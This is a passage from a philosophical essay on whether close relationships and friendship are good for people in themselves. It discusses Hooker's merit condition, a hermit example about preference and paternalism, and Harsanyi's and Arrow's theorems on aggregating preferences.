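Hooker concludes that Bottom's qualities are what matter. He asks us to imagine a man who says he feels strong affection for a saucer of mud. The man does not find the mud beautiful, and it doesn't remind him of anything. His affection is baffling because nothing about the mud warrants it. Hooker thinks affection for a person can be misplaced in a similar way.

Suppose Bottom is a selfish, cruel hypocrite. If Titania knows this and loves him anyway, her feelings conflict with her judgment. If she has no opinion of him, she ought to find her love mystifying. If she thinks he is wonderful, she is badly mistaken. In each case, Hooker says, she is wasting her affection on someone who does not deserve it, and anyone who cared about her would be appalled. He therefore amends his list to say that a deep relationship is good for a person in itself if, and only if, the other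 person has qualities that merit her affection.

The condition is less demanding than it may sound. People can have faults, and they need not be responsible for their good qualities, so we can rightly be fond of someone whose kindness comes from her upbringing. Their good qualities make affection appropriate but not compulsory, since nobody could love everyone who is kind and funny.

But the condition has an odd consequence for families. Hooker thinks people can have a duty to love their relatives. Suppose a good sister loves her bad brother out of duty, while he loves her because she is good. On Hooker's view, their relationship is an element of the brother's wellbeing but not of the sister's, although loving him makes her life morally better.

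Hooker's argument for the condition is not entirely convincing. Titania's friends may be appalled because she could have given her time and affection to someone better. But Hooker himself says that we should distinguish what we give up for something from whether it is a benefit at all. If Titania could be close only to Bottom or to nobody, with the same amounts of pleasure and other goods either way, it is not obvious that being close to Bottom would add nothing. Similarly, if a mother and her grown son still know each other well and love each other after he has become a thug, it would be harsh to say that their closeness is worth nothing to her in itself.

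We also risk confusing what is admirable with what is good for someone, the mistake that critics found in Aristotle's function argument. Titania's love might be undignified and still have some worth to her.

In his 2024 paper, Hooker mentions a less strict view for readers who find his condition too demanding. On this view, a relationship with someone who does not merit affection may still be good for a person in itself, but not as good as one with someone who does. This view seems preferable because it explains why we would want Titania to love a better man, and it doesn't imply that her years with Bottom gave her nothing except pleasure. But it requires us to reject Crisp's judgment that love like Titania's has no value in itself.

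Hedonists don't need a merit condition, because they think the relationship is good for Titania only to the extent that it brings her pleasure. Desire theorists can accept part of the condition. If Titania wants to be with Bottom only because she wrongly believes he is kind, many of them will discount her desire, as they discount other desires that rest on mistakes. If she knows what he is like and still wants him, they can point out that people often want their affection to go to those who deserve it, so Titania may be frustrating one desire by satisfying another. But if she has no such desire, they will find it harder to say that anything is missing.

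*Fit and wellbeing* argues that the standard versions of all these theories overlook whether people's attitudes suit their objects. It concludes that list theories need some of the smallest changes to correct this, which is a reason to favor them. This argument will persuade only people who already think that an unsuitable love is worse *for the lover*. Hooker thinks so, but a hedonist would disagree.

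### Crisp's response

Crisp (2022), in *Deep personal relationships and well-being*, discusses what follows from people's disagreement about such questions, then examines Hooker's account of understanding, affection and merit. He asks how much mutual understanding a deep relationship needs. Hooker answers that no precise amount is necessary. Two people can be close even if one does not know that the other has always longed for children. The question of how much affection is needed is similar. Hooker says he gets a lot of pleasure from his friendly acquaintance with people he passes in his village, but they know far too little about each other to have deep relationships.

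Crisp also suggested that Hooker might require people to love each other *because of* the qualities that merit love. Hooker denies that he requires this. He describes a friend who is a performer, and supposes that he had always admired her talent because it seemed effortless. He learns only decades later how hard she practices and how carefully she studies other people's performances. These are the qualities that merit his affection, but he thinks the friendship was good for him before he knew about them, and would have been even if he had never found out.

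The value of a deep relationship therefore depends on whether the good qualities are there. Since people change, Hooker concludes that a deep relationship can continue after losing its value and later regain it. If two people lose their good qualities in their sixties but remain fond of each other out of loyalty, the loyalty is itself admirable and merits affection. If they remain fond of each other only because they are both snobs, the relationship is no longer good for them in itself, though it may still bring them much pleasure and comfort.

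This answer weakens the argument for requiring merit. Part of the problem with Titania's love was that it made no sense from her point of view. But suppose Bottom has fine qualities that she has never noticed, and she loves him only for his ears. Her love makes no more sense than before, yet Hooker's condition is met. If Bottom then lost those qualities without her noticing, the relationship would stop being good for her in itself, though nothing had changed between them. It is hard to see why his merits should benefit her if they play no part in her love. The comparison with knowledge offers little support, because a belief that is true only by luck does not usually count as knowledge.

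### Being known and liked

Crisp also asked whether the value of a deep relationship is greater than the combined value of the understanding and affection in it. Hooker says it is much greater. If two villains understand each other perfectly but dislike each other, their understanding seems to have no value in itself. Hooker thinks that even between two good people, understanding has negligible value, because facts about one person's character explain so little about the world. Mutual affection without understanding is infatuation, which he thinks is worth almost nothing in itself. So if understanding and affection each had a value of 1 alone, the two together might have a value of 50.

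Hooker's reason for giving understanding so little value is in tension with his claim in his 2024 paper that knowledge about people closely connected to oneself can be more important than knowledge of general matters. If that claim is right, knowing Ann well may be good partly just because it is important knowledge. The two-lives test already allows for this by giving both lives the same amount of important knowledge, but the contrast between the whole and its parts would be smaller.

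*Personal Relationship Goods* (2018), Anca Gheaus's entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, suggests one possible explanation for why being known and being cared about are worth so much more together. Gheaus discusses Iris Murdoch's view that love is the difficult realization that "something other than oneself is real". On this view, love seems to meet a need to be known as one really is, rather than as other people imagine one to be. If an admirer who hardly knows Ruth adores her, he may really be adoring someone he has made up. If a colleague knows her well but does not care about her, she may feel exposed. But if Ann knows that Ruth is proud and forgetful and likes her anyway, Ann's affection is for Ruth as she really is.

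Gheaus describes a related idea from Hegel, that people become conscious of themselves only by recognizing one another. The philosopher Axel Honneth developed it into an account of how people gain self-confidence, self-respect and self-esteem from relationships in which others recognize them. These may be further benefits that relationships produce, in which case Crisp can accept the whole account. But perhaps being recognized is also part of what it is for a life to go well, apart from the confidence it produces.

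If so, we may have to reconsider the good sister and her bad brother. Gheaus says that some of love's value may come from confirming the loved person's worth, and that love can do this only if it is a spontaneous response and not fully under the lover's control. A brother who knows that his sister loves him out of duty might not get much confirmation from her love. Hooker counts the relationship as good for the brother because his affection for her is deserved, but on an account based on recognition, it would also matter whether her affection for him is spontaneous.

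### What is relational about the good

Gheaus defines relationship goods as things that are good for people in themselves and that people can have only by being in relationships. She gives companionship, intimacy and trust as examples. *Personal* relationship goods come from direct dealings with particular people. A right to vote is not one of them, because a person can have it without ever meeting their fellow citizens. Gheaus admits that distinguishing a relationship from its goods is somewhat artificial, since a friendship without affection or trust would hardly be a friendship.

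These goods depend on what at least two people think and feel. Ruth can learn Greek by herself, but she can't make herself Ann's friend or buy a friend. Gheaus cites Elizabeth Brake's example of elderly people who live alone and can't easily get about. With enough money, they can pay someone to cook and clean, but no amount of money guarantees them a caring relationship.

A hedonist can agree that Ann's feelings matter to Ruth, but only because they affect Ruth's experiences. Desire theorists can give them a larger role. Ruth wants Ann to be fond of her, and this desire is satisfied only if Ann is. The good is then relational in that it takes two people to bring it about. But according to desire theorists, it is still good for Ruth because she wants it, which is a fact about Ruth alone. A list theorist can say that the relationship itself makes it good.

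### Replacing a friend

Crisp says he loves his wife because she is beautiful, kind and witty. He asks why he should then favor her over everyone else with those qualities. One might similarly ask what Ruth would lose if someone just as kind and funny took Ann's place.

Hooker answers that people have limited time and affection. It takes years to know someone well, so a new friend could not be an equal replacement for a long time. This explains why replacing Ann would be difficult, but not why it would be impossible. Suppose that Ruth and a stranger had read all about each other, like Sarah and Anne, and that Oberon's juice made them love each other. By Hooker's definition, they could soon have a relationship as deep as Ruth's with Ann. Yet if the stranger replaced Ann, it seems that Ruth would still have lost something.

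Hurka thinks that Ann's happiness matters more from Ruth's point of view than a stranger's does because Ann and Ruth share a history, such as having helped each other or other people, or having suffered through the same bad times. The stranger may have read about those times but didn't live through them with Ruth. *Restating the claims* makes a related point about attachment, that we each need the benefit that goes with a bond, such as a lover's care or a friend's favor, to come from our own partner in it.

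Desire theorists are in a strong position on this question. Ruth wants to see Ann, not just someone with Ann's qualities, so nobody else can satisfy that desire. A list theorist has "friendship" on her list, and it is not immediately clear why one friendship could not replace another. The list theorist can reply that each friendship is a separate instance of the good, so a new friendship could make up for the loss of an old one, but the old one would still be a loss. A hedonist has to say that Ruth would be no worse off if the new friend gave her just as much pleasure and she did not grieve.

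### Acting for a friend's sake

If Ann is in pain and Ruth is a good friend, Ruth will mainly want to relieve the pain. She may realize that this is what friends do, but Hurka points out that if she were acting mainly for the sake of her own friendship, she would in that respect be lacking as a friend. So anyone who thinks that friendship benefits people has to accept that people get this benefit largely by thinking about something else. Hedonists already say the same about pleasure.

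Desire theorists have difficulty explaining how much Ann's good contributes to Ruth's. Suppose Jack cares more about Jill's career than about his own happiness. If satisfying stronger desires benefits people more, Jill's promotion could benefit Jack more than being happy would, which Hooker finds implausible. A list theorist can avoid this problem by saying that Jack benefits from the relationship in which he cares about Jill, not from her promotion.

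### Promoting and honoring friendship

T. M. Scanlon argued in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998) that someone who values friendship will think, first of all, that she has reasons to be a good friend, for example by being loyal and keeping in touch. She will also want to make friends, and may help other people to make them. But Scanlon thinks it misunderstands the value of friendship to conclude that we should bring about as much of it as possible. If Ruth betrayed Ann to make three new friends, we would not admire her for valuing friendship.

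Scanlon was arguing against what he called the teleological view. This view holds that only states of affairs have value, and that the right response to value is always to promote it. Hurka thinks that the view may well be false but that friendship does not refute it. He defends it against Scanlon's argument with three claims:

- Friendship is a higher-level good. It consists mainly in having the right attitudes to other goods and evils, such as wanting a friend to be happy and being sorry when she is in pain.
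- A friend's happiness has more value from one's own point of view than a stranger's.
- Caring about something good is always less valuable than the good thing itself.

Suppose that a certain amount of happiness is worth 20 from Ruth's point of view if it is Ann's, and 10 if it is a stranger's. Hurka suggests that caring about something might be worth a constant fraction of the thing's own value, say one quarter. Ruth's concern for Ann's happiness is then worth 5, while a stranger's similar concern for another stranger's happiness is worth 2.5. If Ruth sacrifices both Ann's happiness and her own concern for it, she loses 25, and would have to bring about ten instances of concern between strangers to make up for it. So even if Ruth thinks only about promoting value, she will usually do best to look after Ann.

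Hurka's third claim also explains why a friend's good comes before the friendship. At the end of *A Tale of Two Cities*, Sydney Carton goes to the guillotine in place of the man Lucie loves. He gives up any future chance to love her to make her happy. Hurka thinks this is heroic because Carton chooses her happiness, the greater good, over his love for it.

The obvious objection is that ten new friendships is not very many to justify betraying Ann. Different figures would raise the number, but some number would always be enough, and Scanlon could say that a loyal friend does not think this way. Hurka has a partial answer, which is that the teleological view is only about value, so someone who holds it can also believe that it is wrong to lie or cheat even when doing so would bring about more good. She can add that it is worse to lie to a friend than to a stranger. But then Ann's protection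 comes largely from a rule against lying that is not based on the value of friendship.

Hurka also considers the alternative view that values call for respect as well as promotion. On this view, it would be wrong to destroy a friendship between two strangers, even to bring about several others. He finds the view attractive, but thinks we have to decide whether it is true of values in general before we can say what friendship requires. If happiness and knowledge call for respect as well as promotion, a good friend will both respect and promote them in her friend's life; otherwise she will only promote them.

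Scanlon and Hurka disagree about how to respond to the value of friendship, not about whether friendship is good *for* the friends. A hedonist or a desire theorist could follow a strict rule against betraying people and keep her view of why friendship is good for friends. So Ruth's loyalty to Ann, however admirable, does not help us decide why friendship is good for them.

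## Can a relationship be good for someone who does not want it, and who may decide?

Desire theorists and list theorists disagree most clearly about someone who does not want friends and is not making any obvious mistake. Suppose a retired schoolteacher has moved to a small island, where he grows vegetables and records the seabirds. For thirty years he had close friends on the mainland, and he remembers accurately what that was like. Nobody drove him away, and being unable to have friends is not why he stopped wanting them. He thinks friendship is a fine thing for people who want it, but he no longer wants it himself, and he is content.

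The hermit is not lonely either. In *The problem of loneliness and the place of teleological action in friendship*, Hildebrand (2025) distinguishes loneliness from solitude, which is being alone without finding it painful. But Hildebrand also describes harms of loneliness other than pain. Lonely people lack affection and moral support, and so does the hermit, though he does not mind. Some philosophers argue, from the experience of prisoners in solitary confinement, that people need others around them to keep a stable sense of themselves and of what is real. So let us suppose that a boatman who brings supplies every week stays to talk, and that this is enough to keep the hermit sane. The remaining question is whether a friendship would be good for him in itself.

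### The alienation objection

Railton says that a person's good would be "intolerably alienated" if it could leave him unmoved, which suggests that a relationship would not be good for someone who does not want it. This remark concerns only what is good for a person. Railton (2003) sets moral value aside in *Facts and values*, so he can allow that the hermit ought to visit his sick sister however little the visit appeals to him.

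Dale Dorsey's version of the resonance constraint is that something is good for a person only if he takes a valuing attitude of the right sort towards it. Applied to the hermit, the objection to list theories is this:

- Having friends is good in itself for the hermit only if he values having them, or would if he were rational and aware.
- He is rational and aware, and he does not value having them.
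- So having friends would not be good in itself for him.

The list theorist has to reject the first premise, which may look difficult because the constraint seems so natural. Fanciullo's *Alienation, Engagement, and Welfare* describes a woman whose job is tedious, whose family is manipulative and whose religion only shames her. It would be absurd to insist that these things were good for her anyway, but a list theorist can agree. A manipulative family is not a loving one, and nobody lists being shamed as a good. A fairer test would be a kind family to which she felt no attachment, and we are less certain about that case.

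Dorsey (2017), in *Why should Welfare 'Fit'?*, observes that nearly everyone finds the constraint plausible but that we have surprisingly little reason to believe it. He tries to supply a reason, with an argument based partly on what it is to be a valuer and on the special relationship valuers have to the things they value. Since the hermit is a valuer, the argument, if successful, would count against saying that friendship is good for him.

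Fanciullo thinks the constraint is too demanding. Babies and cats probably cannot value anything, yet being happy and healthy is surely good for them. We seem to mean the same thing when we call health good for a baby and good for ourselves, which counts against having a separate theory for creatures that cannot value. Fanciullo also imagines someone who spends his whole life enjoying food, dancing and books but never values any of this enjoyment. The constraint seems to imply that his life is no better for him than one spent staring at a wall, which is hard to believe.

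Fanciullo's alternative is that something can be good for a person only if he has some positive feeling in connection with it. This "engagement" need not be a considered attitude towards the good thing itself. Rosati also weakens the constraint, requiring only that a person be *capable* of caring about what is good for him. The hermit cared about his friends for thirty years, so he may well meet her condition. Whether he meets Fanciullo's depends on how he would feel if he had a friend again.

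Suppose the hermit makes a friend when a storm strands an ornithologist on the island for the winter. He resents her at first, but they come to know each other well, and by February he laughs at her jokes and worries when she is late back from the cliffs. He would still rather she had never come, and he considers his fondness for her a weakness. On Fanciullo's view, the friendship can be good for him because he has many feelings about it. On Dorsey's version of the constraint, it is good for him only if his fondness amounts to valuing the friendship, and the hermit would say it does not.

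### Goods that include an attitude

Fletcher thinks that a list theorist can respect Railton's idea without holding that desires make things good. Every item on his list, not only friendship, includes a favorable attitude. Even achievement includes aiming at something. A list that counted it as good for people to fill certain social roles, even if they loathed them, would be open to Railton's complaint. Fletcher thinks that Socrates endorses something like this for the producers in Plato's *Republic*.

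The reply relies on a distinction between two ways a good can depend on a person's attitudes. He may have to favor the good for it to benefit him, or he may need certain attitudes to have it at all. Fletcher accepts only the second kind, and argues that hedonists are in the same position. An ascetic who fears that pleasure will corrupt his soul may want to avoid it. If he feels pleasure anyway, a hedonist has to say it is good for him.

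So while the hermit is alone, he has no affection for anyone on the island and no friendship to benefit from. Once he and the ornithologist are fond of each other, the friendship benefits him even though he wishes he didn't have it, just as pleasure benefits the ascetic who doesn't want it. Fletcher can add that the hermit's earlier life lacked something, although a man with happiness, self-respect and a good record of the seabirds may be doing very well without friends.

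This answers part of the alienation objection, because nobody can possess a good on Fletcher's list and be wholly unmoved by it. But before the storm, the hermit could read the list, understand it, and feel no attraction to the friendship on it. If Railton meant that a person's good must attract him when he considers it clearly, Fletcher has not met the objection. Perhaps he does not need to, since it seems less alienating to tell someone that he would be better off with a friend he was fond of than to tell him that a friend he cannot stand is doing him good.

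### Worth having, and wanted or enjoyed

Hybrid theorists concede more to the critics, because they require the person to want or enjoy the friendship. Parfit sketches a hybrid view on which it is good for someone to be engaged in worthwhile things and to want strongly to be so engaged, though he does not commit himself to any theory, as Heathwood (2020) notes. Joseph Raz, in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), ties wellbeing to success in worthwhile goals that a person has made his own.

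Others hold that wellbeing requires enjoyment. According to PhilPapers, Robert Adams's view is that wellbeing consists in "enjoyment of the excellent". Kagan (2009), in *Well-being as enjoying the good*, argues that people are well off only if they take pleasure in objective goods that they have. The pleasure must be connected with those goods in the right way, which includes believing that they are good, so owning a fine library and being in a cheerful mood is not enough.

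All four views imply that friendship does not in itself benefit the hermit if he neither wants it nor enjoys it. Raz's view is the most favorable to his life before the storm. If studying seabirds is a worthwhile goal and he succeeds in it, he is doing well, and his lack of friends is not a failure, because he was not trying to have any. Adams and Kagan can say that the friendship during the winter benefits him, since he enjoys it and has always believed that friendship is a good thing. On Parfit's version, it seems not to benefit him, because he does not want to be in it.

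But "want" is ambiguous here. In Heathwood's sense, wanting something means finding it appealing. By February the hermit finds the ornithologist's company appealing, whatever he thinks about having a friend, so even a desire theorist can say that her company is good for him. Only theories that judge his good by his considered preference imply otherwise.

A hybrid theorist may therefore not have to give up the claim that relational wellbeing is independent of preference. Part of that claim is that friendship can benefit someone who has no preference for it. Adams and Kagan can accept this part, because a person can enjoy something without having preferred it beforehand. If Parfit's version requires a considered preference, it rules this out.

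The rest of the claim is that when friendship benefits someone who does prefer it, his preference is not what makes it good. Here hybrid theorists can distinguish a condition from a source. Wanting friends might be necessary for benefiting from them without being what makes friendship worth wanting. Similarly, a concertgoer needs a ticket to hear the music, but the ticket does not make the music any better. To support this view, they can point out that wanting to count blades of grass does not make counting them worthwhile.

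The ticket comparison does not fit every hybrid theory. Wall and Sobel (2025) argue in *Hybrid Goods* that some goods, including friendship, get part of their value from their objective features and part from attitudes that those features do not call for. The hermit might have liked a different geologist who was no less worthy of his affection, but he happens to like this one. On such a view, his liking her adds some of the value, so the claim that attitudes do not create relational goods is at best partly true.

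Hurka (2019), in *On ‘Hybrid’ Theories of Personal Good*, doubts that the usual hybrid theories are a compromise. They rely on G. E. Moore's principle that the value of a whole need not equal the sum of the values its parts would have alone. So friendship without enjoyment and enjoyment of something worthless might each be worth nothing, while enjoying a friendship is worth a great deal. Hurka argues that such a theory combines two objective elements rather than one subjective and one objective. This makes sense given Fletcher's ascetic, because although pleasure is a state of mind, on these theories the value of taking pleasure in a friend does not depend on whether anyone wants to take it. If Hurka is right, people who adopt a hybrid theory in order to let the hermit's own attitudes decide will not get that result from it.

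Requiring both parts also excludes some apparent benefits. A child with the flu seems to benefit from enjoying a silly cartoon, even if the cartoon has no merit. If either part were enough, however, a friendship that the hermit neither wanted nor enjoyed would be good for him, and the alienation objection would return.

### The niece and the lease

Suppose that friendship would be good for the hermit. His niece, who owns the island, is sure it would be. She considers canceling his lease so that he will have to move back to the village, where he would probably come to like his neighbors as he came to like the ornithologist.

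Besides accepting a theory of wellbeing, she has to believe that her plan will work, that it will do more good than harm, and that she is entitled to carry it out. A list of what is good for people can't settle whether she is entitled, because that is a question about what people may do to each other.

John Stuart Mill denied that anyone has the right to do such things. In *On Liberty* (1859) he argued that society may use power over an adult against his will only to prevent harm to others, and that the adult's own good is not a sufficient reason. Mill thought some lives were better than others, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says that on some interpretations he combined an élitist view of wellbeing with a strict rule against interference.

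Mill argued in part that people usually know their own circumstances better than anyone else does, and care more about the result. But the niece may be an exception. Mill also allowed that we may seize a man about to step onto an unsafe bridge, if there is no time to warn him, because the man does not want to fall into the river. The hermit already knows that he has no friends on the island, so his niece has nothing to warn him about.

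On Mill's view, she may still reason with the hermit and even beg him. If she succeeds, he will look for friends because he believes he ought to have some, and that may not lead to real friendship. The philosopher Michael Stocker objected that someone who acts for the sake of a friendship is not acting for the sake of the friend. Hildebrand replies that people commonly have both aims, and that a relationship begun out of duty or need can still be a friendship. This seems right. The hermit might go to a neighbor's for supper because he promised his niece he would, and stay until midnight because he likes the neighbor.

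Desire and preference theorists, like list theorists, might side with the niece. If moving to the village would give the hermit stronger desires and satisfy more of them, a summative desire theory implies that moving would be good for him. An informed-preference theorist might tell him that he does not really know what he wants. These theorists need a rule against interference as much as anyone else does.

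List theorists sometimes try to build the protection into the list. According to the encyclopedia, one could count autonomy, meaning living one's own life in an informed and reflective way, as good in itself, and Hooker lists it alongside friendship. The niece's plan would then deprive the hermit of one good to give him another. But a good on a list can be outweighed. If losing control of where he lives lowers his well-being by 6 and the friendships he would make raise it by 10, the plan leaves him better off by 4. Listing autonomy therefore gives the niece a reason to hesitate, but to conclude that she must not cancel the lease, we have to add a principle like Mill's or give autonomy so much weight that almost nothing could outweigh it.

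### Fasting and starving

In *Women and Human Development* (2000), the philosopher Martha Nussbaum argues that governments should secure ten central capabilities for every citizen, at least up to a threshold. One of them is affiliation, which includes being able to live with and care about other people. For adults, she thinks governments should generally aim to make people able to do these things, while respecting their choice not to. She gives the example of someone fasting, who may eat as little as someone starving but has the option to eat.

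The hermit and Ruth both lack friends, but they differ as someone fasting differs from someone starving. The hermit knows how to make friends and could take the boat to the village any week, whereas nobody in Ruth's town would befriend her. A survey that recorded only how many friends each of them had would miss this difference.

Some philosophers make similar proposals about loneliness. Kimberley Brownlee, whose work Hildebrand discusses, defends a right against social deprivation, and Zohar Lederman argues for a duty to create conditions that would eliminate loneliness. If such a right resembles most others, the hermit can have it without exercising it. It is harder to say what the right requires of everyone else, because a government can run a ferry and keep a village hall open but cannot supply people who are fond of him. He can have friends only if other people are willing to befriend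 him. If all the villagers became hermits too, none would have done wrong by Mill's standard, but each would have lost the ability to have friends, which Nussbaum thinks everyone should have.

Nussbaum's aim also leaves open whether the hermit is missing anything. It concerns what governments should provide, and one can accept it while believing that unused capabilities do people no good in themselves. It is attractive because list theorists and desire theorists could both support it.

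### Whose list is it?

A rule against coercion does not remove every worry about list theories. Even if the niece leaves the lease alone, she might be wrong, or arrogant, to think that the hermit's life lacks something. Critics call list theories élitist because they imply that things can be good for people who neither want nor enjoy them. As the encyclopedia points out, a theory could be both élitist and true, but the complaint can be read as a doubt about the evidence. The people who write these lists are mostly academics, and they tend to include knowledge, achievement and the appreciation of beauty. They might well have believed in these goods even if the goods did not belong on the lists.

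Friendship is less open to this suspicion than most goods, since people value it almost everywhere, but what they call friendship varies. *Friendship as a Non-Relative Virtue* (Friedman 2021) uses Nussbaum's distinction between "thin" and "thick" definitions of a virtue. A thin definition only identifies a part of life that everyone has to deal with, which for friendship is association with other people. A thick definition describes how to deal with it well. Aristotle's thick definition of the best friendship requires sharing a life with someone equal and similar to oneself, and wishing her good as one wishes one's own. People with different thick definitions can still argue about the same thing. Friedman argues that Aristotle's account of friendship and erotic love shows the limits of his culture, and proposes to revise it.

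This helps answer the charge that lists encode one culture, but it makes the hermit harder to criticize. Friedman thinks it very hard to deny that everyone needs contact with others and even some fellow feeling towards them. The hermit meets that need through the boatman. To say that he lacks something important, we need a thicker definition, such as a shared life between equals, and others may reasonably ask why it should apply to him. Many societies have also honored hermits. A fourth-century Egyptian Christian might have criticized this one for spending his solitude on birds, but not for seeking it.

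Liberal principles can be parochial too, because respecting people's choices does not protect those whose choices one has decided not to count. Mill excluded what he called "backward" societies from his principle of liberty, and thought despots might govern those societies to improve them.

*Ubuntu* is a southern African word for humanness, often explained by the saying that a person is a person through other persons. In *Toward an African Moral Theory* (2007), Thaddeus Metz develops it into a principle that actions are right insofar as they promote harmony between people and wrong insofar as they fail to develop community. People are in harmony when they identify with each other, by thinking of themselves as "we" and joining in common projects, and show solidarity, by caring about and helping each other. Metz offers this as a philosophical theory, not as a record of what any particular community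 believes.

A villager who accepted this view might begin by complaining that the hermit had left a common life in which other people had a share, and ask who would now teach the children about birds, rather than whether friendship was good for him. Her complaint is mainly moral, and it could be justified even if the hermit were as well off as anyone. But it also shows that the test case assumes his solitude affects only him. Brownlee allows for a related point, that people have an interest in contributing to others' lives as well as in receiving care.

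Metz's principle does not obviously support the niece. In his later work, he argues that coercing innocent people is a seriously unfriendly way to treat them. If she forced the hermit back to the village, she would hardly be treating the two of them as "we". Other interpreters of *ubuntu* might demand more conformity from the hermit, and he is odd enough to have reason to worry about that.

Philosophers who start from Aristotle and philosophers who start from *ubuntu* both think that living with others matters for its own sake, so the idea is not merely a habit of one culture. This gives some support to relational goods. But they agree about community in a broad sense, which gives less support to the close, private friendship that English-speaking philosophers usually put on their lists of goods.

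### What the hermit's preference shows

Even if friendship can be good for people who don't want it, the hermit's preference may still be evidence of what is good for him, without determining it. Hausman and McPherson think preferences are evidence of wellbeing when people are concerned with their own good and judge it reasonably well.

The hermit meets both conditions better than most people. He moved to the island for his own sake, not because he thought he was a burden to his friends. He has also lived both kinds of life and remembers them accurately. So even a list theorist should treat his choice as evidence that solitude is better for him on balance. Friendship could still be good for him, because he may be giving it up for the sake of other goods, such as calm and time for his work.

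Someone's choice of solitude is weaker evidence that solitude is good for them if people often choose it when it is bad for them. Suppose, using invented figures, that 900 of 1,000 retired teachers would be better off with friends and 100 would be better off alone. If they judge well, perhaps only 5% of the 900 (45 people) and 60% of the 100 (60 people) will choose solitude, so about 57% of those who choose it are better off alone. Now suppose that shyness and false beliefs about being unwelcome lead 30% of the 900 (270 people) to choose solitude, along with the same 60 people from the smaller group. Then only about 18% of those who choose it are better off alone.

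To check how reliable preferences are, we need some independent idea of wellbeing, but not a complete theory of it. People who disagree about why friendship is good can agree that someone who stays at home because he wrongly believes that nobody likes him has probably made a mistake about his own good.

The niece therefore has two reasons to leave the hermit alone. She has no right to make him move, and he is probably a better judge of his life than she is. Only the second reason depends on how good his judgment is. If he had gone to the island because he wrongly believed his old friends were tired of him, his preference would be poor evidence of what was good for him. She would still have no right to cancel the lease, but she ought to write and tell him they keep asking after him.

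## What is lost when preferences are added together?

A council deciding whether to keep a village hall open has to consider the preferences of hundreds of people. The usual advice is to turn each person's preferences into numbers and add them up. Critics of this method often object to the adding, though some of the trouble comes from the numbers themselves and some from the questions people answered to produce them.

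### Harsanyi's theorem

Bentham told his readers to sum the good and bad effects of an act on everyone. Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, finds no argument in his work for summing them rather than combining them in some other way. Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, supplied one. In its modern form, it has three assumptions:

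- Each person's preferences between risky prospects obey expected utility theory.
- The ranking of those prospects for society as a whole obeys it too.
- If everyone is indifferent between two prospects, they are equally good for society. If someone prefers one of them and nobody prefers the other, the preferred one is better. (Economists call this a Pareto principle.)

Someone who obeys expected utility theory can compare any two prospects and ranks them consistently. Her ranking of two prospects stays the same if we mix an equal chance of a third into both, and she treats no outcome as infinitely better than another. We can then represent her preferences on a numerical scale. Suppose that, for Ruth, we assign dinner with friends a utility of 1 and an evening alone a utility of 0. If she is indifferent between a quiet lunch and a gamble with a 70% chance of the dinner and a 30% chance of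 the evening alone, the lunch has a utility of 0.7.

Harsanyi proved that the social ranking must follow a weighted sum of such utilities:

U(x) = w₁U₁(x) + w₂U₂(x) + … + wₙUₙ(x)

Here U(x) is the social value of an outcome x, U₁(x) is the first person's utility from it, w₁ is the weight on her utility, and n is the number of people. The full formula also has a constant, which does not affect the ranking because it is the same for every outcome. The weights are positive, since otherwise society could be indifferent to a change that one person wanted and nobody opposed.

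It is not obvious why society should add the utilities and not, say, multiply them. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi’s Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, explain it with an example about fruit, which works equally well with theater tickets. Imagine that Ruth and Ann would each like a ticket, and that neither cares whether the other gets one. Under one plan, a coin toss decides whether both get tickets or neither does. Under another, the coin decides which of them gets the only ticket. Each has a 50% chance of a ticket under either plan, so both are indifferent, and the plans must be equally good. Since the social ranking obeys expected utility theory, the value of each plan is the average of the values of its two outcomes:

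½V(both) + ½V(neither) = ½V(only Ruth) + ½V(only Ann)

If V(neither) is 0, then V(both) = V(only Ruth) + V(only Ann), which is a sum.

The weights come from similar reasoning. Suppose a ticket for Ruth alone has a social value of 3, and a ticket for Ann alone has a value of 2. If Ruth is indifferent between a book and a 40% chance of a ticket, and Ann does not care either way, a book for Ruth alone must have a value of 0.4 × 3 = 1.2. A book for Ruth and a ticket for Ann together then have a value of 1.2 + 2 = 3.2. Ruth's weight is 3 and Ann's is 2, but the theorem does not determine what either weight ought to be.

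### An evening together or apart

This silence about the weights matters in practice. Three housemates rate an evening apart and a shared meal as follows:

| | Evening apart | Shared meal |
|---|---|---|
| Ben | 6 | 4 |
| Clara | 6 | 4 |
| Dev | 2 | 5 |
| Total | 14 | 13 |

The evening apart wins by 14 to 13. But Dev may use small numbers for strong feelings. If we double his ratings to 4 and 10, the meal wins by 18 to 16. His preferences have not changed, since he still prefers the meal and would accept the same gambles. (Adding 10 to both of his ratings would not change which option wins, because both totals would rise by 10.) So knowing more about what Dev prefers will not tell us which scale to use.

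Harsanyi thought that we could compare people by imagining ourselves in their place. In an example quoted in Broome's *Lessons from economics*, Harsanyi compares what he would get from a new car with what a friend would get from a new sailboat by asking what he would get from the boat if he had his friend's skill and love of sailing. Broome's *Extended preferences* (1998) argues that preferences cannot support such comparisons, even if they include preferences between living one life with one person's characteristics and another life with someone else's. Broome treats this as a reason to deny that all our information about wellbeing comes from preferences. He has also suggested, as the philosopher Jake Nebel reports, that when we judge whose benefit counts for more, we are already comparing the benefits. Nebel disagrees, but on either view the ratings do not show how much Dev's meal matters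 compared with Ben's evening alone, so we have to judge that ourselves.

Suppose instead that, in the original ratings, Ben and Clara each underrated the meal by 2 because they expected the others to be bored. With those mistakes corrected, the meal wins by 17 to 14. The error here was in what Ben and Clara believed about the meal, not in anyone's scale, and they could have discovered it by asking each other or by sitting down to eat. Each problem can also make the other harder to notice. Someone who doubled Dev's ratings but left the mistakes uncorrected would choose the meal, which may be the right answer, but they would have reached it for a bad reason.

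### Arrow's theorem

A vote would avoid the problem of scales, because Ben and Clara outvote Dev whatever numbers he uses. In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow asked whether any method could turn people's rankings into a ranking for the group without using information about how strongly they felt. He wanted it to meet four conditions:

- It produces a complete and consistent ranking, whatever rankings people start with.
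- If everyone ranks one option above another, so does the group.
- The group's ranking of two options depends only on how people rank those two.
- No single person's preferences always prevail.

Arrow proved that no method meets all four when there are at least three options and at least two people.

Majority voting can fail to give a consistent ranking. Suppose the housemates add a film to their options. Ben ranks the evening apart first, then the meal, then the film. Clara's order is film, evening apart, meal, and Dev's is meal, film, evening apart. Different majorities then prefer the evening apart to the meal, the meal to the film, and the film to the evening apart.

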